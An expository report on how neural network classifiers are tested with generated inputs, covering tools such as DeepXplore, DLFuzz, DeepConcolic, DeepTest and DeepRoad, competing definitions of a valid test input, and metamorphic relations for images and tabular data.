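# Validity of generated test inputs and distribution-aware testing of neural networks

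## How neural networks are tested with generated inputs

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs match the correct answers on a large collection of labelled examples. Developers then usually test the network on labelled examples kept out of training and report the share it gets right. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) points out that this figure describes performance only on data from the same source as the training data. Such data tends to lack rare conditions. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) cites a Tesla on Autopilot that crashed because the system failed to recognise a white trailer against a brightly lit sky, a case absent from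 Tesla's test set.

A test input generator is a program that creates new inputs for a trained network, usually to find ones the network gets wrong. It reports a failure when the network's output differs from the generator's expected answer. A reported failure is a true failure only if the input is valid (roughly, a person who knows the task could confidently label it) and the expected answer is still correct, and neither is guaranteed.

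### Why a classifier answers everything

Ordinary software can refuse bad input. A square root function, for example, has a precondition, a requirement that its input must meet, and raises an error when given a negative number. A classifier has no such check and accepts any array of numbers with the right shape. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier that labels a picture of a car as an animal. The last layer typically turns the network's scores into confidences that add up to one across the classes, and the classifier returns the class with the highest confidence, even if no class fits the input.

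Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, explain how invalid inputs complicate the testing of neural networks. In a conventional program, the code that rejects invalid input is separate from the code that processes valid input, so testers can target either part. In a network, both kinds of input pass through largely the same neurons, and the output usually has no value reserved for "error". A wrong answer on an invalid input therefore looks the same as a wrong answer on a valid one.

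Meaningless inputs are also by far the more common kind. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, uses greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 possible shades per pixel, which allows roughly 10^1888 different images. Nearly all of them look like television static. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) call this the semantic manifold problem, meaning that the images people find meaningful occupy a tiny part of the space, and nobody can say exactly where its boundaries are. A search guided only by the network's output will tend to leave that part, and it is fairly easy to construct a noise-like image that a network classifies as a cheetah with high confidence.

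### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the correct output for a test. Dunn and colleagues write the true labelling as a function O, and say that a test with input x fails when the network's top class differs from O(x). Nobody has a program that computes O, and if they did, they would have no reason to train a network. People can label images one at a time, but this is too expensive when a generator produces thousands.

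Most generators avoid the problem by starting from a seed, an existing input whose correct label is known. The generator changes the seed, accepts the change only if it is within some limit on size or kind, and assumes that the new input has the same correct label. For images, the limit is usually a maximum distance ε between the seed and the new input. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Other methods restrict the kind of change instead, for example to adding artificial fog or shifting the brightness.

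This is a useful technique, but Dunn and colleagues describe a limitation. A test that stays within ε of a seed can reveal only sensitivity to changes smaller than ε. Raising the limit would reveal more faults, but would also make it less safe to assume that the label stays the same. In a pixel-level generator, label preservation usually depends on a threshold that somebody chose by hand.

Testers can also find errors without any labels by comparing several networks trained for the same task. If the networks disagree about an input that has a correct answer, at least one of them must be wrong. The method doesn't work on inputs with no correct answer, so when two digit classifiers disagree about a smear, the disagreement isn't evidence of an error in either one.

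### Three families of generator

Riccio and Tonella classify generators by what they alter. Pixel-level generators alter the raw image. The best-known are DeepXplore, which looks for inputs on which several networks disagree; DLFuzz, which looks for tiny changes to an input that change one network's answer; and DeepConcolic, which solves equations to find an input that activates a chosen neuron. DeepTest, which tests self-driving cars, applies domain-specific changes to its seed images. All of these tools explore only inputs close to their seeds.

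Latent-space generators use a generative model, a network trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data. The model turns a short vector of numbers into an image. Instead of editing pixels directly, the generator alters the vector, as in SINVAD, or the model's internal activations, as in Feature Perturbations, the method of Dunn and colleagues. The resulting images can be very different from any existing example, but the generative model and its training data limit their quality.

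Model-based generators alter an explicit description of the input and then render it. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, which adjusts the curves that trace a handwritten digit or the centre line of a road. The approach needs a faithful description of the domain. Car and aircraft makers routinely build such descriptions, but someone would have to create one for ordinary photographs.

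### Pixel-level generators in detail

Several of these tools search for wrong answers and high neuron coverage at the same time. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in a test set. Pei and colleagues introduced it as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute.

Code coverage is useless for testing neural networks. In their experiments, ten randomly picked inputs executed all of the code behind every network, while neuron coverage never went above 34%. Neuron coverage led to a line of work on coverage-guided testing. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and describes the common loop, in which a tool mutates seeds, measures coverage and uses the result to choose the next mutations. The loop rests on the assumption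 that wider coverage makes errors more likely to surface.

**DeepXplore** takes an unlabelled seed that several networks all place in the same class c. It picks one of the networks at random and changes the image so as to maximise a joint objective:

(the other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated)

The first two terms push the networks' answers apart, and the third raises coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. DeepXplore maximizes the objective by gradient ascent. Unlike training, it changes the input and keeps the networks' parameters fixed. The gradient gives the effect of a small change to each pixel on the objective, and DeepXplore repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the objective until the chosen network's answer differs from the others'.

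Left alone, this procedure could change any pixel in any way. Pei and colleagues therefore filter each step through a constraint meant to imitate something physical:

- *Light* adds or subtracts the same amount at every pixel, so the image only grows brighter or darker.
- *Occlusion* confines the change to a single small rectangle, as if something covered part of the lens.
- *Blackout* darkens many tiny squares, to imitate dirt on the lens.

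When DeepXplore tests Android malware detectors, it may add entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares the app's permissions and components, but it may not delete entries or change the code. The malicious behaviour therefore stays in place, which is a reason to think the label is still correct. The constraints on images are weaker because they govern the style of the change and do not by themselves ensure that a digit under many black squares is still readable.

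The tool was fast and found many disagreements. From 2,000 seeds per network, Pei and colleagues obtained between 827 and 1,968 disagreements on each of three MNIST classifiers, and at least 1,969 on each of three classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They warned against reading much into such counts for vision tasks, because slight variations on one bad image can produce many disagreements from a single underlying fault.

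DeepXplore's evidence that coverage helps is open to question. In one MNIST run, adding the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776 but made them more "diverse". Diversity was measured as the average pixel distance from the seed, which rose from 237.9 to 283.3. The coverage term therefore moved images further from their seeds, but that distance has to stay small when a generator relies on seed labels.

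DLFuzz (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) is named after fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program randomly altered inputs until it fails. It compares a network's predictions for an original image and an altered copy, so it doesn't need several networks for the same task. It alters the image to raise the network's confidence in the runner-up classes (four by default), lower its confidence in the original class, and raise the outputs of ten selected neurons to increase coverage. By default it selects neurons that past tests have activated often, but it can instead select rarely activated neurons, neurons with large weights, or neurons close to their threshold. An altered image becomes a new starting point if it improves coverage and remains close to the original. DLFuzz records a failure when the predicted class changes. Guo and colleagues reason that the two images look the same, so one of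 the two predictions must be wrong.

DLFuzz changes its seed images much less than DeepXplore does. On LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, the L2 distance from the seed was 0.28 for DLFuzz and 8.26 for DeepXplore. DLFuzz also produced over three times as many failures in the same time, on average across six networks. Its developers looked through all 366 generated images and found none whose identity had changed. This is decent evidence that DLFuzz preserves labels, although the developers were checking their own tool and used only 20 seeds per network. Dola and colleagues later applied a different standard, fit with the training data, and judged many DLFuzz images invalid.

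**DeepConcolic** comes from concolic testing, a technique that alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and solving formulas that describe its possible paths. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, carry it over by way of a property of the common ReLU neuron, which passes on its input when that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Fix which neurons are on and which are off, and the whole network reduces to linear equations and inequalities that a standard solver can handle. The tool then proceeds as follows for neuron coverage:

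1. It finds a neuron that no test has activated, together with the existing test that comes nearest to activating it.
2. It writes down the constraints that keep every neuron in the earlier layers in its present state and switch the target neuron on.
3. It solves for the input that meets these constraints with the smallest change from the existing test.
4. It keeps the new input if it lies within a set distance of some input whose class is known, and searches again if not.

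A new input fails when the network gives it a different class from its nearest known neighbour. Sun and colleagues call an input that passes step 4 "valid", but they mean only that it is close to a labelled input, not that a person could recognise it. They allowed a generous distance when collecting failures. Either every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the L∞ norm), almost a third of the way from black to white, or 100 pixels could change by any amount.

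DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage on MNIST under the L∞ norm, compared with 81 to 83% for DeepXplore, but DeepXplore finished in seconds, while Sun and colleagues let DeepConcolic run for up to twelve hours. The failure rate depended heavily on how they measured distance, even before considering whether the generated images made sense. Among tests built for neuron coverage on MNIST, 13.93% were failures under the L∞ norm and 0.53% under the pixel-count limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the order reversed, with 0.79% under the L∞ norm and 5.59% under the pixel-count limit.

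Kang and colleagues doubt that pixel-level findings are very useful to engineers, because the pattern that causes a failure is unlikely to occur in practice and it is unclear how to fix the failure. Riccio and Tonella are slightly less critical, and consider pixel-level tools better suited to security testing, where an attacker might craft such a pattern on purpose. Both objections depend on some notion of which inputs are likely to occur.

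### The training distribution and the models that imitate it

The training distribution describes how likely each possible input is under the process that produced the training data. For MNIST, a slightly slanted 7 is likely, a 7 speckled with black squares is very unlikely, and static practically never occurs. Inputs likely to have come from that process are in-distribution, and the rest are out-of-distribution. A classifier's measured accuracy applies only to in-distribution inputs. An out-of-distribution image can still be recognisable, as the speckled 7 is.

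The training distribution has no known formula, but a generative model can approximate it from examples. Test generators and validity checks mainly use three generative model designs.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short vector, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that vector. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. Training penalises poor reconstructions and vectors that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution. Because that distribution is known, a user can draw a random vector from it and decode the vector into a new image. A VAE also tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so it can be used to test whether an input resembles the training data.

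A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained in competition. The generator turns random vectors into images, and the discriminator estimates whether each image it receives is real or generated. As training proceeds, the generated images gradually become harder to tell from real ones. In a conditional GAN, the user also supplies a class, which serves as the image's intended label. GANs have produced sharp, detailed images, and moving in a straight line through their latent space can smoothly change an object's position, size or rotation. Unlike a VAE, a standard GAN has no encoder and does not estimate how probable a particular image is.

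A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds varying amounts of random noise to real images, and the network learns to predict the added noise. To create an image, the user starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. Many diffusion models also accept a text description that guides the result, so a tester can ask for a particular object in a particular setting.

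All three designs learn from a finite sample. Kang and colleagues concede that the VAE in their own tool learns the space of plausible digits only from its training set and may represent that space poorly, and they treat its practical value as something to test by experiment.

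## What makes a test input valid

Papers on testing neural networks use "valid" for several different properties. A valid input may be one that is likely under the training distribution, that a person can recognise, that looks realistic, that could occur where the system will operate, or that obeys the rules of its domain. These properties are easy to confuse because an ordinary photograph usually has all of them. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini et al., 2025) describes valid inputs as those that fit the distribution and constraints of the training data, then cites Riccio and Tonella, who consider an input invalid if human experts cannot confidently recognise and label it. If every training image has a black background, a legible digit on grey paper is valid under Riccio and Tonella's definition but not under the first.

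The properties also differ in what a tester would consult to settle a dispute about an input, which may be the training set, a person's judgement, the physical world or a written specification. The choice matters because failures on inputs rejected as invalid are not counted.

### Likely under the training distribution

Dola and colleagues treat an input as valid if it belongs to the distribution that the training examples represent. They start from what developers expect of a trained network. Write V for the valid inputs, N for the network and S for the ideal correct behaviour. The expectation is then

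Pr( N(i) = S(i) | i ∈ V ) ≥ 1 − ε

The claim is that the network answers correctly on an input from V except with some small probability ε, which here is an error rate, not a limit on distance from a seed. The claim doesn't cover inputs outside V, so a wrong answer there doesn't contradict it.

Membership in the training distribution is a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary function's precondition. Dola and colleagues suggest enforcing it as an actual precondition by putting the network behind a detector that returns an error for out-of-distribution inputs. Testers would then test the network only on inputs the detector accepts, and test the detector itself on a wider range.

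The drawback of defining validity by the training distribution is that accidents of data collection become part of the definition. MNIST digits have black backgrounds because of how the dataset's creators prepared the images, although recognizing digits on grey paper is the same task. If developers added a few thousand digits on grey paper to the training set, a test image of such a digit would go from invalid to valid without changing.

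The definition also sets no boundary between valid and invalid inputs. Every input has some probability density, so a tester has to pick a threshold. The density is itself an estimate from a model of the training set, so whether an input counts as valid can depend on which model the tester chooses. Dola and colleagues first judged inputs with a VAE, which accepted more than half of the images that DLFuzz made for each of their MNIST classifiers. They then tried PixelCNN++, a generative model that computes an image's probability pixel by pixel, and it rejected all of them.

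### Recognisable to a person

Riccio and Tonella formally define what this report calls semantic validity. An input is valid if human domain experts can recognise it, meaning that a person "can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". The label must come from the task's own set, so a sharp photograph of a car is valid for a vehicle classifier but invalid for an animal classifier. The person must also be confident, so a smear is not a valid digit if they can only guess which digit it is.

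The verdict on an input depends on who judges it and what they are asked, but not on how the training images look. Riccio and Tonella mention experts in their definition, but their study used 220 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. That seems fine for digits, though it would not be for X-rays. For each digit, the workers chose one of the ten classes or "not a digit". For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they chose among the class the generator expected, the class the network predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". "Another real-world object" also covers things outside the 1,000 classes, so the question was slightly looser than the definition.

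People also disagree about which images are valid. Two workers judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the workers disagreed. For MNIST, the workers agreed on at least 93% of the images from every generator. For SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, they agreed on only 68% to 76%, so roughly a quarter to a third of the generated house numbers have no verdict. These are presumably the borderline images, where the definition is hardest to apply.

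Semantic validity suits tasks that people do by looking. It fits less well when the correct answer is a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. An expert may be unable to label many ordinary loan applications with confidence, even though those applications are valid.

### Realistic in appearance

A realistic input looks like an unaltered record of something real. Riccio and Tonella distinguish realism from validity with the example of a digitally modified photograph of a dog, which can look extremely unrealistic even though people still recognise the animal. Conversely, a photograph of a car is entirely realistic but invalid for an animal classifier.

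The same people may judge both the realism and the validity of a test image, but they judge realism by asking whether it could be a real photograph and validity by asking what it shows. Tests of self-driving software often use rendered roads, and viewers can often tell that they are rendered. A strict realism requirement would exclude these tests even though the road and its lanes are clear.

Researchers also commonly measure realism with the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance, which both pass images through a network trained on photographs. The Inception Score is higher when the network classifies each image confidently and the images span many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of generated images with those of real ones. Both metrics describe whole collections, so they can show that a generator's output is poor on average but not whether an individual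 test input is valid.

### Possible where the system will work

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight for a driving system. By this standard, a test input is valid if it could arise in the physical world and falls within the stated conditions. Snow on a motorway is physically possible, but it is outside the domain of a car approved only for dry roads.

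Ghobari and colleagues describe SmartInside AI, a company that sells systems for detecting anomalies in images of power grids and other infrastructure. To test a system before deploying it in a new region, the company alters existing images to imitate the local weather. In one case, it added snow to a photograph taken in South Korea to imitate conditions in Canada. These tests are meant to go beyond the conditions in the original photograph, so a density model trained only on photographs like the original might well reject a good test.

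Three of the snowy versions show how several notions of validity can operate in a single judgement:

- One shows ordinary snowfall, and experts would accept it.
- Another shows a white-out, and Ghobari and colleagues call it invalid because even an expert could not see an anomaly in it.
- The last has snowflakes added in a nonsensical way, and they call it invalid too.

White-outs happen in Canada, so the white-out image is possible and perhaps realistic. It is invalid only because nobody can label it. The image with the nonsensical snowflakes is invalid because no camera would record it, even if the equipment is still visible. A company might reasonably want to know what its detector does in a white-out, even if there is no correct answer about the equipment, because this would test whether the system detects when visibility is too poor.

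Operating conditions matter because, as Ghobari and colleagues point out, invalid inputs can reveal errors that would never occur within the system's intended boundaries, and testing them takes time away from finding errors that would. But somebody has to write the conditions down precisely enough to check an image against them. *RBT4DNN* (2025), which presents a method for generating test images from written requirements, ran into this problem in its evaluation. Checking the images against precise specifications would have been preferable, but the method exists because such specifications are missing. Instead, the co-authors independently judged whether random samples of the images met the requirements, then combined their assessments.

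### Consistent with the rules of the domain

Written rules work better for tabular data, in which each input is a record with named fields. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, studied a network that accepts or rejects loan applications. They identified 94 limits on the values of fields, 19 fields that may not change, and 10 relationships between fields. One relationship links the instalment I, the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the number of payments T:

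I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Suppose a record shows a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months. The formula gives an instalment of about 332. If a generator changes the instalment to 200, each field is still believable on its own, but the borrower would repay only 7,200 in total, so no real loan on these terms could have produced the record.

Simonetto and colleagues collect the rules in a set Ω and call a record feasible if it satisfies every rule in Ω. They also give each rule a penalty that is zero when a record satisfies the rule and grows with the violation. For an equality, the penalty is the absolute difference between the two sides. A program can therefore check a record exactly, without a density threshold or a panel of judges.

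Obeying the rules is necessary but not sufficient. Every record of a real loan satisfies Ω, but a record can satisfy Ω and still describe no real person, because the rules cover only what somebody thought to write down. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) separates feasibility, which is whether a record satisfies the rules, from plausibility, which is whether it looks coherent to an expert. Plausibility is the tabular version of realism, and the paper's example of an implausible record is an applicant whose stated income doesn't fit their employment status.

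Some rules only limit what an attacker can change. Dyrmishi and colleagues list fields such as blood group and date of birth that must stay as they are, because an attacker could not change them. A patient with another blood group is still possible, so a tester who only wants possible records has no reason to impose this rule.

Results depend heavily on whether a test enforces the rules. Simonetto and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that raises the network's error, on applications that the network had rejected. Without the rules, the attack fooled the network on 22.2% of the applications, but none of its altered records satisfied the rules. A search designed to minimise rule violations found valid records that fooled the network for 97.5% of the applications. The first attack's failure to find valid records that fooled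 the network therefore did not show that the network was sound.

Simonetto and colleagues say that images have no such constraints, but this is true only of individual pixels, which can take any shade. Photographs follow physical rules about light and perspective. Nobody can write those rules as formulas over pixels, so testers of image classifiers rely on density models and human judges instead.

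### Hard cases

The two most common standards for a valid image are that it fits the training distribution and that people can recognize it. An image can meet either standard and fail the other. The table classifies some difficult inputs by both standards, with an ordinary digit and an image of static for comparison.

| | Likely under the training distribution | Unlikely under the training distribution |
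|---|---|---|
| **People can confidently label it** | A slightly slanted 7 on black | A legible digit on a grey background; a house number in black and white; a white trailer against a bright sky; an obviously edited but recognisable dog |
| **People disagree about the label** | A hurried digit that one reader takes for a 3 and another for an 8 | The same digit on a grey background |
| **Nobody can label it** | A house number too blurred to read; a collage of real textures that depicts nothing (according to VAE-based checkers) | Television static |

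Automated validity checkers can reject inputs that people still recognise. Riccio and Tonella found that DeepXplore and DLFuzz often left MNIST digits with backgrounds that were not fully black. Two checkers that flag images a variational autoencoder (VAE) reconstructs badly rejected many of these digits, although people could read them. DeepJanus redraws house numbers without their colours. The checkers, trained on colour photographs, rejected all but one of the 100 redrawn images, but people could still make out house numbers in many of them.

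The trailer is like the scene in the Autopilot crash that Pei and colleagues cite. That scene was real, a driver would have recognised it, and it fell within the conditions in which people were using the system. The trailer's place in the table depends on the threshold, because collecting road images will eventually produce such a scene, but very rarely. A density model gives low scores to both rare and meaningless scenes, and the score alone doesn't separate them, which is why the treatment of rare scenes matters in safety arguments. The edited dog is in the same cell if the training photographs contain no similar edits, but unlike the trailer, it could not have come straight from a camera.

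SINVAD generated ImageNet images that workers judged to show no real object. Riccio and Tonella describe one as an incoherent patch of disparate elements. The VAE-based checkers accepted all of SINVAD's ImageNet images because their VAEs had learned small visual features from a huge variety of photographs and could rebuild almost anything made of those features. But a photographer would almost never produce such an image, so it is likely only under the checkers' approximation of the training distribution. A better density model might reject it.

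A blurred house number can pass a distribution check even if the density model is perfect. SVHN images are crops of only 32 by 32 pixels, and Riccio and Tonella suggest that the low resolution explains why workers found generated house numbers hard to recognise. Cropping street photographs to this size will sometimes produce an image that nobody can read, and that image is in-distribution by definition.

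A hurriedly written digit can expose a gap in the definition of semantic validity. One reader may confidently label it 3 and another 8, and since both labels belong to the task's set, the image seems to qualify. Riccio and Tonella's rule, as worded, would count it as valid because both workers assign it some class. They left images with conflicting labels out of their check on label preservation, which seems right, since there is no agreed answer to compare with the network's.

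### Why a valid input can have the wrong expected answer

Suppose a generator starts from a house number 5 and changes it until people read it as a clear 1. The new image is recognisable, realistic and in-distribution, but its expected label is still 5. If the network correctly classifies it as 1, the generator reports a failure. SINVAD produced an image of this type from SVHN when Riccio and Tonella started every generator from the digit 5.

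Validity depends only on the input, whereas label preservation also depends on the seed. Television static has no correct label to preserve, while a valid input may or may not keep its seed's label. A density model cannot be used to check whether the label has changed, because it receives only the new image and not the seed. Riccio and Tonella make this criticism of automated checkers, which test only whether an image fits the original data. Human workers can settle both questions by choosing a class, which shows that the image is recognisable and gives the answer the network should have produced. An image that has changed class can therefore still be used as a test once somebody corrects its expected answer.

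The problem is perhaps clearer in tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing an applicant's status from employed to unemployed. The change affects only one field and leaves a possible record, but the new applicant is a greater risk, and a lender would probably be right to refuse the loan. A testing tool that still treated approval as the correct output would wrongly report a failure. Domain rules don't prevent this error, because a record whose fields are consistent with one another may still deserve a different decision.

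### How papers measure validity

In their 2025 survey of coverage-guided testing, Guo and colleagues write that the validity of inputs has "multiple dimensions", including correct format, meaning and naturalness. They list 26 studies that checked the validity of generated inputs, 8 only automatically, 8 only by hand and 10 both ways. They also list 36 studies that counted failures or reported their proportion, and 16 of these are not among the 26. Those 16 may have limited the size of their changes, but the survey lists no check on the inputs they generated.

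The automatic measures assess different properties. The Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance assess realism. Other studies reported the average distance between new inputs and their seeds, or the average perturbation size. These measure how much a generator changed its seeds, which is at best indirect evidence of validity. People may still be able to read the black-and-white house number even though it is far from its seed, whereas the unemployed applicant has a different correct answer from its seed after a change to one field.

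Even methods designed to check validity can conflate it with preserving the seed's content. The tool that Ghobari and colleagues built takes an original image and an altered version, and classifies the pair as valid or invalid depending on whether the alteration is legitimate. It combines 13 measures of similarity, including pixel differences, structural similarity and the reconstruction error of a VAE. This suits a company that alters photographs of power grids and needs to preserve their essential content. The classification would mean little for an image generated from a random point in a latent space, because there is no original to compare it with.

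A single evaluation may also use more than one way of judging validity. *XMutant* (2025) presents a fuzzing tool that draws on methods for explaining a network's decisions. It used ChatGPT to judge the validity of altered film reviews, on the grounds that manual judgement of text is subjective and can be inconsistent. For images it used SelfOracle, one of the two VAE-based checkers in Riccio and Tonella's study, along with human assessors, who judged both validity and label preservation. A language model may judge text more consistently, but its verdicts are still a matter of judgement. The validity rates from ChatGPT and SelfOracle cannot be compared directly, because the first counts reviews that ChatGPT accepts and the second counts images that resemble the training data.

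## Keeping the correct answer when an input is changed

Most generators assume that a seed's label carries over to the changed image, and Riccio and Tonella found that it does not always do so. Testers can state the assumption more precisely as a metamorphic relation, which pairs a change to the input with the change it should cause in the output. For a program p, the relation is

p(f(x)) = g(p(x)) for every input x

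where f changes the input and g changes the output.

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with the sine function. Because sin(−x) = −sin(x), a tester who knows that sin(π/2) = 1 also knows that sin(−π/2) = −1. Because sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), the tester knows that sin(5π/2) = 1 too. This gives the tester two new tests without looking up any more answers. Most relations for images are like the second one, in that the input changes but the output should stay the same.

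### Where a relation breaks

The sine relations are theorems, but relations for images are assumptions about what people would see, and they hold only for some images and some strengths of change. A handwritten 7 turned by ten degrees is still a 7. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so a network that answers 9 is right, but the generator reports a failure. Retraining the network on that image with the label 6 would teach it a wrong answer. Light fog leaves the lane markings visible, so the correct steering angle stays the same. In thick fog nobody can see the road, so the image has no correct steering angle, and a sensible driver would slow down or stop.

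*Datamorphic Testing* (2019) attaches an applicability condition to each change. The condition checks the input and the settings of the change, and if they pass, the result is guaranteed to belong to the program's input domain. The examples come from face recognition, where a change might add glasses or make-up to a portrait. The condition doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. It would allow a 6 to be rotated into a 9, since a 9 is also a valid digit. To keep the label, a tester needs a stricter condition, such as a limit of 30 degrees on all rotations, and has to work one out for every change and every task.

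A change can also go wrong in its execution. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (2024), a study of AI models that edit images on instruction, sets three requirements:

- *Alignment* means that the edit does what the tester asked. If a "rotated" image has not rotated, the network will pass the test and the tester will wrongly give it credit.
- *Faithfulness* means that the edit leaves everything else alone. An edit that should only close the eyes in a portrait may also alter the nose or hair, and then the expected answer may be wrong.
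- *Validity*, in this study, is close to what this report calls realism. An edit can close the eyes and touch nothing else, yet leave a hard edge around them that real photographs rarely show.

### Steering angles and DeepTest

Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three networks that steer a car from camera images, all of them high-placed entries in a public competition. They assumed that the steering angle should barely change if the same scene is brighter, blurrier, foggy, rainy, or slightly shifted or rotated. Requiring exactly the same angle would produce many false alarms, because a car can safely take slightly different angles. Too generous a tolerance would hide real errors. They therefore tied the tolerance to the network's usual error:

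(labelled angle − angle for the changed image)² ≤ λ × MSE

The labelled angle is the one recorded for the seed. MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unchanged images, and λ is a multiplier that the tester chooses. With λ = 5, the squared error on a changed image may be up to five times the MSE.

This test is quite loose. The networks' outputs run from −1 to 1, representing steering angles of up to 25 degrees in either direction. One network, Chauffeur, had an MSE of 0.06. If the MSE is on the same scale as the outputs, λ = 5 allows Chauffeur to deviate by about 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees. Epoch, with an MSE of 0.10, could deviate by nearly 18 degrees. Because the less accurate network is allowed a larger deviation, the two networks' failure counts are not directly comparable.

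The number of failures the tool reports also depends heavily on λ. For simple changes such as blur or a small shift, it reported 23,391 failures at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10.

A large rotation changes the correct steering angle, so a test that expects the original angle can raise a false alarm. To avoid this, Tian and colleagues dropped every combination of simple change and strength that moved the network's average error too far from its error on the original images. This filter removes most changes that alter the correct angle, but it can also hide serious faults. If a slight darkening confused the network on nearly every image, the average error would rise sharply and the filter would drop that darkening from the tests. Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to rain and fog, for which they assumed that the correct angle stays the same, or to images from a search that stacks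 several changes to raise neuron coverage.

They then reviewed the failures reported at λ = 5 and marked a case as a false positive if the network's output was safe.

| Change | Reported failures | Judged false positives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |
| Stacked changes | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |
| All | 6,339 | 130 | 2.1% |

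A 2% false-positive rate is low, but the developers were judging their own tool and called the check subjective and approximate. They checked whether the steering was safe but did not check whether a camera could have recorded the image. The total also overstates the variety of faults, because 4,112 of the fog failures came from a single network, Rambo.

### Weather from a generative model

Zhang and colleagues found DeepTest's weather images unconvincing. DeepTest makes fog by dimming an image and mixing in a smoke texture, but real fog looks thicker with distance. It makes rain by drawing lines over the picture, without the wet windscreen and blurred view that real rain causes. When a network steers badly on such images, testers can't easily tell whether the network or the test is at fault.

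DeepRoad generates snowy and rainy driving scenes with UNIT, an image translation model that combines VAEs and GANs. Separate encoders map sunny and snowy frames into the same latent space, and each kind of weather has its own decoder. To add snow to a sunny frame, the tool encodes the frame and decodes the result with the snowy decoder. Training doesn't require photographs of the same road in both kinds of weather. Zhang and colleagues used sunny driving footage and 1,000 frames each from YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain. Training penalizes the model if it fails to recover the original frame after translating it to snow and back, which encourages it to keep the content of the scene.

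The penalty does not guarantee that a generated image keeps the original's content. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that trees or cars may go missing from the generated images, which would threaten the relation. A missing tree probably makes no difference to the steering, but a missing car might. Zhang and colleagues also lacked a good standard for realism, so they printed sample images for readers to judge.

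DeepRoad counts a failure when the network's steering angles for the sunny frame and its translated version differ by more than a fixed bound. Unlike DeepTest, it doesn't use the labelled angle, so a network that was wrong on the sunny frame and right on the rainy one would also count as failing. In the rain tests, raising the bound from 10 to 40 degrees reduced the number of failures from 710 to 71 for Chauffeur and from 656 to 0 for a network called Rwightman. A third network, Autumn, had 5,279 failures at both bounds.

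Autumn's result looks suspicious. The car can steer 25 degrees each way, so a difference of more than 40 degrees means the network swung almost from one extreme to the other, or produced impossible angles, on thousands of frames. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. The test itself could also be the cause. Autumn uses optical flow, an estimate of how things move between consecutive frames, but DeepRoad translates each frame separately. If the rain texture jumps from frame to frame, the estimated motion will be wrong, and real rain might not have the same effect. Rambo, which produced most of DeepTest's fog failures, also takes differences between consecutive frames as its input.

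DeepRoad includes an input filter as well, but it is a guard for a car on the road, not a check on the generated tests. It works as follows:

1. It passes an image through VGGNet, a network trained on ordinary photographs, and extracts features that describe the image's content and texture.
2. It compresses these features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. In the experiment it kept three.
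3. It averages the distances from the image to the nearest training images. The experiment used the nearest 100 out of a sample of 600.
4. It rejects the image if the average exceeds a threshold, and the system can then ask the driver to take over.

At a threshold of 2.5, the filter rejected all of the rainy images and 85% of the snowy ones, but also 21% of ordinary sunny images. These images were all real, and Zhang and colleagues did not run the filter on the images that DeepRoad generated. If the generated weather is realistic, the filter should reject most of those images too, and the tests would then cover conditions in which a car with the filter would not steer.

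### Adding objects to real scenes

A relation can also change the answer in a known way. A tool that pastes a car into a street scene can update the label itself, because the added object and its position are known.

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) describes a tool that cuts objects out of real photographs and inserts them into others. The detector should still report the original objects as before. To keep the scenes realistic, the tool doesn't rotate or blur the inserted objects, and it places them without overlapping existing objects. An image with a car in the sky, for example, would be of little use for testing how a detector performs in driving.

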